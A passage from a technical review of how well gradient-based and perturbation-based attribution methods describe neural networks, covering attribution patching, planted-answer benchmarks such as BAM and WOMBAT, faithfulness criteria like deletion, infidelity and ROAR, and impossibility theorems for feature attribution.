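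The uncorrected estimates were already good in this study. For factual prompts on Gemma-2-9B, their total error was 1.8 per cent of the total size of the exact effects, while Zhang and Wang report 60.8 per cent for the same model and kind of task. However, the first figure covers every neuron in a layer, and the second covers only the five most important components. Changing one neuron out of 14,336 is also a much smaller intervention than replacing the output of a whole attention head. Kramár and colleagues similarly expect attribution patching to work better on small components than on whole layers.

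Because errors recur across prompts, Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct estimates of each component's average effect on new prompts without taking more measurements. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts and tested the corrections on 100 other groups, using the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The corrections reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts, but increased it by 52 per cent on the recipient task with Qwen2.5-7B.

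They suspect that selection bias caused the failure, because they had measured the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its usual error. Adding a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the amount missing from the average estimate and is less than twice as large. For an analysis of 100 prompts, checking the largest estimates directly was better than calibrating in every setting. Where the correction helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the extra measurements that calibration required.

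### Models in which the gradient is exact

A researcher can also use a hidden feature as the readout, to ask which earlier features caused it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention.

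They first build a replacement model for one particular input and denoising step. They make three changes:

- Each feed-forward block that they analyse becomes a transcoder, a network that predicts the block's output from its input by means of sparse features. (A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs an activation from itself.) A stored error term makes up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
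- The attention weights stay fixed at their values on this input.
- Each normalisation step divides by a fixed number instead of recalculating it.

The replacement model gives the same output as the original model on the original input. As long as the same features stay active, its remaining steps are all linear. The pre-activation of a later feature is therefore a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, the input and the stored errors. An earlier feature's contribution is exactly its activation times the gradient.

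The gradient's prediction is exact because the calculation holds fixed things that a real change might alter. Suppose a later feature's pre-activation is an attention weight of 0.8 times a value of 5, which gives 4. Removing an earlier feature lowers the value to 3 and also, through the query, lowers the attention weight to 0.2. With the attention weight frozen, the pre-activation falls by 1.6, to 2.4, as the gradient predicts. In the original network it falls by 3.4, to 0.6, so the gradient misses more than half of the effect. The calculation would also miss an inactive feature that the change activates.

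Mazur and colleagues state that their method shows where information flows through attention, but not why the model attends there. The stored errors also leave part of the target unexplained. Earlier features accounted for 84 per cent of what the method set out to explain when the target was a text feature, but only 46 per cent when it was an image feature. For image features, another 30 per cent came from error terms, which cover both what the transcoders failed to reproduce and features the search did not follow further.

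### Checking the predictions in the original network

Mazur and colleagues removed features in the original image model, because removing them in the replacement model would mostly confirm the calculation that produced the predictions. They used 86 attribution graphs, which are networks of estimated influences leading to a target feature. From each graph they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time, and measured how the pre-activations of the other 29 changed. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the output of the original feed-forward block at one position.

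Mazur and colleagues compared these changes with the total strength of the paths between the two features in the graph. For image targets, the rank correlation averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 across graphs. For text targets, it averaged 0.55. They compare the image result with a mean of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported for a language model in 2025. The two ablation tests were related but not identical, so the closeness of these averages doesn't mean much.

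With correlations of this size, the graphs often identify the stronger influences but are unreliable for a particular pair. Features with similar predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The test used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs predicted the right direction. The predicted influences also have no units, so they can't be compared directly with the size of the actual effects. The 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies and are not a random sample of features.

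Other experiments tested the effect on the finished image. In graphs for 20 image features, text sources accounted for about 90 per cent of the attribution at the first denoising step and 5 per cent at the last, which suggests that changing text features should work only early. Multiplying the activations of text features for "cat" by −30 during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images. Doing the same during the last two steps never removed it. This supports the predicted timing, but it can't confirm the size of any estimated effect, because a gradient describes small changes and this change was very large.

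Another experiment compared attribution graphs with a simpler way to choose features. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Over 240 images of objects in unusual colours, suppressing only the image feature for red gave the requested colour 56 per cent of the time. Also suppressing three text features chosen from an attribution graph raised this to 82 per cent. The simpler method, which requires no gradients, chooses text features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature. Suppressing three of these instead of the graph's three gave 77 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 14 per cent of images compared with 22 per cent.

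## Which method finds an answer that was planted in advance?

When two maps of the same state disagree, a researcher usually can't tell which is right, because nobody has an independent list of the inputs a trained network depends on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where only the centre stamps the time in the corner of its images. The network might rely on the tissue or on the timestamp, and its accuracy wouldn't show which.

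Researchers have tried to get around this by planting the answer. Some alter the training data so that the network has to use a known cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with the hint pixels for their Atari agents. Others write the weights by hand, so that they know every step of the computation.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each of the ten objects appears equally often in each of the ten scenes, so the object and scene give no information about each other. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should be brighter in a map of the object network than in a map of the scene network.

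To verify this, they removed each part in turn. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. With the scenery greyed out, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. Removing the other part didn't lower either network's accuracy.

They also varied how useful pasted dogs were to a network that classified scenes. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent when dogs appeared only in those scenes, but only from 95 to 93 per cent when they appeared in all ten scene classes.

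Yang and Kim tested gradient-based maps but not occlusion. They used three measures:

| What a good map should do | Which maps did best |
|---|---|
| Make the object brighter for the object network than for the scene network | Grad-CAM, then SmoothGrad |
| For the scene network, give an object less saliency than the scenery it covers | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient |
| Change little when a dog-like patch, optimised to leave the output almost unchanged, appears in the image | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient |

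On the third measure, most of the other methods highlighted the irrelevant dog in more than 80 per cent of images. Multiplying the gradient by the input partly explains this. If a pixel's derivative stays at 0.1 while its value goes from 0.2 to 0.9, gradient times input rises from 0.02 to 0.09, even if the output stays the same.

If one patch covered the whole pasted region, we could work out how occlusion would do on the last two measures. The covered image would be the same with or without the dog. For the third measure, the uncovered images also have nearly the same output, so the two occlusion scores would be nearly equal and occlusion would do well. On the second, it would succeed whenever the scene network is more confident without the object, which Yang and Kim report for 86.7 per cent of correctly classified images. Occlusion has an advantage here because these measures also define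 importance by the effect of changing part of the image.

### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used whole backgrounds as the planted answer. They placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to associate each background with its animal.

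They compared each method's maps with two target masks. The strict mask marks the whole background and none of the animal. The relaxed mask weights the background by the map that the same method produces for that background without an animal. The scores below measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. LIME and KernelSHAP are the only perturbation methods in the table. VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image.

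| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal when a network relies on the background. But the test hardly distinguishes between them. Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed in the weight-randomisation tests, scores about as well as KernelSHAP. Self-consistency also raises a method's score on the relaxed mask, which may be why VarGrad scores best on that mask and almost worst on the strict one.

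A more basic problem is that the planted answer may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The 97 per cent therefore shows that the background is enough for the network, but the network may also use the animal, so a map that highlights the bird could be correct. If the sky and the bird are each enough, occluding either one may change the output very little, as with the redundant inputs of the capped unit.

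A survey of 54 people suggests that a map can expose a planted background without persuading most people to reject the network outright. Participants saw gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Most of those who saw maps of a network with planted backgrounds said the maps didn't highlight what they expected. The median ratings of that network were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network.

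### Labels that force the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues made the rest of the image uninformative so that a network had to use the planted cue. They kept each image's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, only to images whose new label was positive. With r = 0.5, the new label is independent of the original photograph, so any accuracy above 50 per cent has to come from the artefact or from luck. Each pair of bird species had 200 test images, and the probability of reaching 95 per cent accuracy on them by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

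Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they measured the share of a map's total absolute saliency that fell inside the region where the artefact could appear. They expected this share to be close to 100 per cent, even on images without the artefact, because a network can also use the artefact's absence as evidence.

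None of the five methods consistently came close to finding the planted answer. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at points between the input and many baselines, did best. When the right region covered 40 per cent of the image, it put an average of 69 per cent of its saliency there, or about 3.3 times as much per pixel as outside the region. A random map would put 40 per cent there. LIME, the only perturbation method in the comparison, did worse than GradientSHAP.

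The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A perturbation method can hide a watermark with a patch, but covering an empty corner doesn't create one, so the map can be blank where a missing watermark determined the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the maps during training. A network that becomes more accurate on these labels must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the saliency should grow. It grew most clearly and consistently for GradientSHAP on watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and artefacts.

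Expecting nearly 100 per cent is arguably too strict for a gradient map, though. Suppose the artefact covers 10 per cent of the pixels, with derivatives of 1 inside its region and 0.1 outside. The region's share is

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53 per cent

even though every pixel inside it ranks above every pixel outside. The small derivatives outside may be correct, because high accuracy shows only that the rest of the image rarely changes the predicted class, not that it has no effect on the score. A share of 53 per cent would make the artefact harder for a person to notice, but it wouldn't prove that the method had misdescribed the network.

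The test is also easier than the usual task, because the researcher knows where to add up the saliency. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often confirm a cue someone already suspects but seem poor at revealing an unexpected one.

### Networks with hand-written weights

Altering the data leaves some doubt about what the network learned, but setting the weights by hand removes it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes four hand-written networks with memory cells that classify strings of symbols perfectly. All five attribution methods tested on them produced incorrect heatmaps.

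Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, did the same for chemistry. They wrote 14 graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. In every layer, each atom receives a message from each of its neighbours that is the product of three terms, one for the sender, one for the receiver and one for the bond. The network sums the atom's messages, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. With suitable weights, an activation can mean something as specific as "a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons".

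Every network classified all its test molecules correctly, including more than five million without the motif. The correct map marks all the atoms in any occurrence of the motif. Each network has two versions of its output. One takes a maximum over the atoms and has no upper limit, and the other is capped at 1.

Each score below is the probability that a map ranks a random motif atom above a random atom outside the motif, averaged over molecules and then over the 14 networks. Ranking atoms at random would score 0.5 on average.

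| Method | Maximum output | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The plain gradient fails completely on the capped output because that output saturates whenever the motif is present. With the maximum output, the gradient reaches only one occurrence of the motif, so it misses any others in the same molecule.

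Shapley value sampling is the perturbation method closest to occlusion. On the capped output, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for only two of the 14 motifs, compared with 11 for integrated gradients. Part of the gap comes from sampling error, since larger samples improved the Shapley results. SubgraphX searches for an important group of connected atoms and gives every atom in that group the same score.

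GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did little better than chance, but this is weak evidence about removing atoms as a method. GNNExplainer optimises a mask, and for one molecule Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 settings without finding one that worked. PGExplainer trains another network to score each bond from the final activations of the atoms at its ends. Most of those activations are zero in these networks, so it receives the same input for many bonds.

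Matuszek and colleagues didn't test ordinary occlusion, but we can work out its result on the capped output from their design. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom. If a molecule contains the motif once, deleting any motif atom lowers the output from 1 to 0 and deleting any other atom changes nothing, so the map highlights exactly the motif atoms. If the motif occurs twice in separate places, no single deletion changes the output, so the map is blank.

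### How integrated gradients credits the wrong atom

Integrated gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15 per cent of the molecules for one motif, which includes a nitrogen attached to two CH₂–CH₃ chains. In one of the failures, the nitrogen has a fourth neighbour, a CH₃ carbon outside the motif. This carbon gets a higher score than two of the motif's atoms.

At the point α on the path from the zero baseline to the molecule, each of a message's three terms equals α, so every carbon sends the nitrogen a message of α³. The activation for "at least four carbons" is therefore

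C = max(0, 4α³ − 3)

which stays at zero until α reaches about 0.91. Above that point, a small change to the extra carbon passes through the network as follows:

1. Raising the carbon's input from α to α + ε changes its message from α³ to α³ + εα², so C rises by εα².
2. The rise in C increases another activation in the same nitrogen, which stands for a four-carbon nitrogen with the two required chains.
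3. Once α is large enough, that increases an activation in the next carbon of the motif, and then one in the carbon after it.
4. The last of these activations raises the output.

The carbon's gradient rises abruptly at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. Integrated gradients adds this peak to the carbon's score.

Deleting the extra carbon from the complete molecule leaves the output at 1, because the network has a separate route for nitrogens with three carbons. If this carbon goes from zero to its full value while the rest of the molecule stays fixed, the output drops from 1 to 0 and returns to 1. The fall and the rise cancel, so the occlusion score is 0. Integrated gradients follows a different path, on which no equal fall cancels the rise.

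Matuszek and colleagues then used this weakness to build a network on which integrated gradients would fail. They started with a network for a three-atom motif, on which the method had produced perfect maps for all 9,999 test molecules. They added layers that repeatedly pass activations on only if an atom has an active neighbour, which is always true in these molecules. The predictions stayed the same, but only 7.6 per cent of the maps were perfect. The two networks differ only on inputs that aren't real molecules, such as one with a carbon at 97 per cent strength. Occlusion that deletes whole atoms never uses such inputs, so it should give the same map for both networks.

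### How far the results carry

The ranking of methods depends heavily on how the network represents its input. Matuszek and colleagues also wrote a network with a more conventional type of layer. This one detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. On this network, the plain gradient scored 0.788, integrated gradients 0.708 and Shapley value sampling 0.649. The network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, so replacing an oxygen with the zero baseline changes nothing. The plain gradient did better partly by accident, because it gave oxygen credit for derivatives with respect to other elements. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their networks to declare one method better than another, and say that the failures they found may be more or less common in trained networks.

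*AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic tests, similarly concedes that its settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks. Yang and Kim defend simple tests by arguing that a method that fails an easy one will probably fail a harder one, but this isn't always true. The plain gradient scored 0.5 on the capped molecular networks because their output is exactly flat, and a trained classifier's raw score usually isn't flat.

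Simple cues can also make a method look better than it is. A watermark or a pasted dog occupies one compact region, which suits methods that use patches or superpixels. Zhou and colleagues' blurred borders and dimmed centres are less compact, but they still have a fixed place in the image. None of these cues resembles evidence that depends on a relation between distant parts of an image.

### A planted answer for a hidden unit

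BAM, the debugging tests, Zhou and colleagues' artefacts and WOMBAT all score explanations of a network's output, not of its internal states. The language-model circuits that Syed and colleagues used are internal, but researchers inferred them from trained models instead of planting them.

WOMBAT could supply a test for internal states, since every hidden activation has a written definition. The activation C for "at least four carbons" is easy to work out by hand. With the molecule at full strength, C = 4 − 3 = 1, and the correct map contains the nitrogen and its four carbons. With a zero baseline, the scores for the input entries that identify each element are:

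| Method | Each carbon | Nitrogen | Atoms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Occlusion of the whole atom | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The integrated gradients scores add up to 1 once the four bonds receive their own 0.083 each.)

All three methods find the right five atoms. The plain gradient works because C isn't saturated, although the same network's capped output is saturated. The extra CH₃ carbon is now a correct answer because C depends on it. A test that used the motif as the planted answer for this hidden unit would count that carbon as an error.

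## When can one method serve as the ground truth for the other?

Planted answers exist only in networks that researchers have trained or written for the purpose. For other networks, researchers usually alter the inputs that a map marks as important, re-run the network, and treat the change in the readout as the truth. They can also check a perturbation against the gradient. Both checks can be sound, but an occlusion score and a gradient exactly measure different, narrow quantities, so each can correct the other only on the quantity it measures.

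### Conditions for trusting a perturbation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ before anyone runs it.

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second requirement is validity, meaning that the network must have been trained on the altered inputs or with a penalty that prepares it for them. According to the paper, gradients fail on agreement because a local slope needn't match the effect of removing a word, and occlusion fails on validity because zero vectors and arbitrary masks fall outside the training distribution.

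The paper comes from Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet these conditions and presents it as the remedy. The team therefore has an interest in concluding that nobody can reliably explain an ordinary network after training. The paper's definitions are still useful, but its judgments of the two methods are too general. A gradient satisfies agreement whenever the change is small enough, and an occlusion score always agrees with the intervention that produced it.

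A perturbation can serve as the reference only if the researcher is also asking about the same finite change that the perturbation makes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

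Correcting either of the first two factors alone lowers the score by 4. Such single-correction measurements are the right reference for an applicant who wants to know which one correction would help most. They don't correctly divide up the total, because they add up to 13.5 and the four factors together contribute only 9.5. The Shapley value divides the total correctly but gives those two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice listing the two largest reasons would omit both.

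It is easiest to make occlusion a valid ground truth when the model was trained on inputs with parts removed. Steerling-8B was trained this way, on texts missing anything from a few words to nearly all of them. Most image classifiers have had no comparable training on images partly covered by grey squares.

If the readout falls when a region is painted grey, the replacement caused the drop, even when the altered input is off-distribution, as Hase and colleagues argued. It is riskier to infer that the readout depended on what was in the region, because the grey patch may have an effect of its own. For a hidden unit, a researcher can estimate that effect by placing the patch on plain background inside the unit's receptive field. If the activation changes there too, part of the measured effect probably comes from the patch.

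Interactions between patches need separate tests. An image cut into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, so in practice one would remove a random sample of pairs and larger groups, and compare the effect of each removal with the sum of the single-patch scores for the patches removed. If they match, the single-patch scores can also serve as a reference for groups of that size.

### Deletion, insertion, infidelity and ROAR

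To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes elements in the order a map ranks them, highest first, and records the readout after each removal. A low average readout means the top-ranked elements were needed. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the elements in the same order, so a high average means the top-ranked elements were enough.

Both curves depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so doubling every score in a map doesn't change them. Each map also sets its own order of removal, so two maps produce different altered inputs. One map can therefore score better than the other either because its pixels carry more evidence or because removing them disturbs the network more.

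Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and in this report's notation it is

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [r(x) − r(x − I)])²

where φ is the vector of scores and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The product φ · I is the fall in the readout that the map predicts, and the bracket is the actual fall. Lower is better. The formula treats the scores as slopes, so a researcher has to divide an occlusion score by the size of the replacement before using it here. The distribution of I is a free choice, which turns out to matter a great deal.

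ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with off-distribution inputs by training a new network on the altered images. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, retrains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has learned to handle the gaps, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels don't supply.

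The accuracy of a new network trained after pixels are removed tells us more about the data than about the original network. If two pixels are always equal and the original network uses only the first, a correct map ranks the first pixel highest. But when that pixel is removed, the new network can learn from the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map looks wrong. The shape of the removed area can also carry information, since a dog-shaped grey area still shows that there was a dog.

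ROAR has no straightforward version for hidden units because it retrains the network, and unit 37 in the new network may have nothing to do with unit 37 in the old one.

### Tests that a method passes by construction

Single-element occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition, and it has zero infidelity for the same reason if I removes one element at a time. The capped unit h = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 0.5) shows how far the choice of I decides the winner. The table gives the infidelity of each method, with its scores converted to slopes:

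| Change to the input | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0089 |
| One input at a time goes to zero | 0.125 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Both inputs go to zero together | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each method has the lowest infidelity on the kind of change it was built from. With normally distributed noise of a fixed size, SmoothGrad would have the lowest infidelity, because infidelity is a squared error and SmoothGrad's scores are the least-squares slopes for that noise.

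The same thing happens with less exact tests. In Huber and colleagues' insertion test on Atari agents, occlusion maps made with black patches scored well only when the test also used black to cover the image.

Removing single patches is a fair test of a gradient map. If the gradient predicts the effects well, that is informative, because nothing in its definition guarantees it. An occlusion map can't fail this test, since it records the effects of those same removals, so outscoring the gradient map doesn't show that occlusion is more faithful. Testing an occlusion map requires changes that weren't used to make it, such as removing larger groups of patches, using a different baseline, or filling patches with generated content.

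### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different map scores best on each of three common criteria. The input has four features, all equal to 1, and the readout is 20. Setting each feature alone to zero lowers the readout by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively, so the occlusion map is (12, 3, 2, 1). The other two maps are B = (2, 4, 3, 1) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3).

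Comprehensiveness is how much the readout falls when the two top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those two are kept. The paper reports infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the deletion and insertion averages can be calculated from its readout values.

| Criterion | Better if | Occlusion map | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals | low | 0 | 25.5 | 28 |
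| Deletion | low | 6.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Sufficiency | low | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Insertion | high | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The occlusion map is best on the first two criteria and worst on the other three because the features interact. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone lowers the output by only 2 or 1, respectively, but removing both lowers it by 19, because features 1 and 2 contribute just 1 without them. Deletion and comprehensiveness both remove features, but their results differ because deletion also counts the first step, where removing feature 1 has a large effect.

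This is a proof by construction, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not how often they occur in trained networks. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is correct in general, because a map can be read as a claim about which features the readout needs, which features are enough for it, or how much removing each feature would change it.

Once someone has chosen one of these claims, running the network gives a definite answer, and the other criteria are irrelevant to it.

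### Scores that depend on how much remains

A map can also score well on a criterion for reasons other than its quality. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this problem in two measures for language models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat a word's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each word with that probability and is high if the model's output stays close to the original, while Soft-NC removes each word with that probability and is high if the output changes a lot.

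Suppose one map scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives the squares of those scores (0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04). The ranking is the same, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 2 words for the first map and 1.26 for the second, so the output will usually stay closer to the original with the first map. Soft-NC also removes more words for the first map, so that map tends to do better on both measures just because its scores are larger.

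Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores in a map to the same power, which is chosen for each map so that every map keeps the same expected share of words. If the target share is one half, the power is 1 for the first map and 0.5 for the second, which makes the two maps identical. Repeating the test for target shares from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each map.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models with the corrected measures, Huang and Chan's gradient-based method did well at identifying words whose removal changes the model's output, but no method dominated at identifying words that are enough by themselves to preserve it. Huang and Chan designed both the measures and one of the methods tested, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The correction also doesn't settle whether the measures are valid, because they remove a word by setting its embedding to zero, which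 was among the weaker options in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

### Equal scores for different maps

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. At each step, the network picks the next stop, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. In a deletion test, Afifi perturbed the customer each method ranked highest and checked whether the network's choice changed. With gradients, it changed in 46 to 52 per cent of steps, depending on the network. Averaged over six networks, the three methods' rates were within 2 percentage points of one another.

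The maps nevertheless differed in which inputs received the most saliency. For networks with a standard attention encoder, gradients put about 60 per cent of the saliency on capacity and demand, whereas integrated gradients put the largest share, more than 40 per cent, on time windows. DeepLIFT put its largest share on a group that includes the state of the route so far. Some of this difference is expected because integrated gradients, unlike a plain gradient, includes the size of the input.

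Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the test perturbed whole customers, while the attributions disagreed about each customer's features. Two maps could pick the same customer, one because of order size and the other because of delivery time, and score the same on the test. Perturbing only the time windows, and then only the demands, would show which map was more faithful. Afifi did not include an occlusion map in the comparison.

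### The gradient as the reference

The derivative gives the exact effect of an infinitesimal change, which any perturbation can only approximate. In a ReLU network, the derivative is also exact for finite changes that don't switch any ReLU on or off, because the network is linear over that range. The three-input unit from the first worked example has a sum of 2 and a derivative of 1 for its third input, so that input can fall from 3 to 1 before the unit switches off. Replacing it with 1.5 must therefore lower the activation by exactly 1.5, and an occlusion program that gives any other result has a bug.

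The same check works on a full network. A researcher records which ReLUs are active on the original input and on the altered one. If the two patterns match and any max-pooling layers pick the same positions, every point on the line between the inputs shares that pattern, and the gradient must predict the resulting change exactly, apart from rounding. A grey square usually switches many units, so the check is mostly useful for faint changes. Transformers with smooth nonlinear functions have no regions where they are exactly linear, but the prediction should still improve steadily as the change to the input shrinks.

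Making the step size too small introduces rounding error. Near a value of 10, standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent differences smaller than about one millionth. An error of that size shifts the estimated slope by 0.1 when the step is 0.00001, but by only 0.0001 when the step is 0.01. A sensible test therefore uses several step sizes to find a range in which the estimate stays constant.

A gradient method can serve as the ground truth for a perturbation method only if it computes the true derivative. Guided backpropagation and other methods that alter the backward pass don't predict the effect of small changes, so we can't conclude anything about the perturbation from a mismatch with them.

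### Why a zero gradient does not prove independence

A readout is independent of an input if changing that input never changes the readout, whatever the other inputs are. The capped unit depends on both inputs, even though both of its derivatives are zero at (1, 0.5).

A nonzero result from either method proves that the readout depends on the input. A nonzero derivative means that some small change to the input would change the readout, and a nonzero occlusion score means that the replacement did change it. A zero from either method doesn't rule out dependence. So if the code is correct and one map is blank where the other is clearly bright, the bright map shows that the readout depends on that part of the input, though not how much that dependence matters to the question being studied.

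Software can also report a zero where the derivative isn't zero. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. At x = 0, though, both ReLUs receive an input of zero, where the usual convention sets their derivatives to zero, so the backward pass returns 0. ReLU inputs of exactly zero are uncommon inside a network with biases, but a blank input, such as a black background encoded as zero, can produce them.

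### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients can't serve as a general reference for how a network behaves near an input, even though it uses derivatives, as gradient saliency does, and covers a finite change, as occlusion does.

Their user wants to decide between two descriptions of that behaviour, for example whether the readout rises or falls as feature j increases within a distance δ of its actual value. The user sees only the feature's score. The theorem applies under these assumptions:

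- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the readout is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the distance δ.
- The set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

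A user who follows the rule has some lowest chance of being right across all rising networks, and another across all falling networks. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. A coin flip is right half the time in each case, which also adds up to 1, so in the worst case the score is no better than guessing.

The proof works by changing the network far from the input, which affects the score but not the local behaviour. For example, take two functions of one input, r(x) = x and r(x) = min(2x, 2 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But their gradients at x = 1 are different, 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

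The theorem doesn't cover occlusion scores, because they aren't complete in general, but the example still applies to them. With a zero baseline, occlusion also gives 1 for both functions. Replacing the input with 0.9 instead of zero gives readouts of 0.9 and 1.1, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend essentially this approach, running the network many times on the changes the user cares about.

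The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also doesn't apply to the gradient for small enough changes. As published, the result for small changes uses one distance for all networks. That can't be right for a rich set of networks, because a ReLU network can be flat for a tenth of any given distance and steep after that. The safe distance has to depend on the network, and it can't be determined from the gradient alone.

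A worst-case theorem gives little information about typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple family r(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to a tenth of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether it mattered.

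Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance. Each image feature was a single pixel, which may have influenced the output too little for a fair test. At smaller step sizes, the output sometimes didn't change at all because of limited numerical precision.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that summary because it proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof relies on equally good models that rank the features differently, so it doesn't rule out a perturbation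 or a gradient being exact for one particular network.

### Intervention results as training labels

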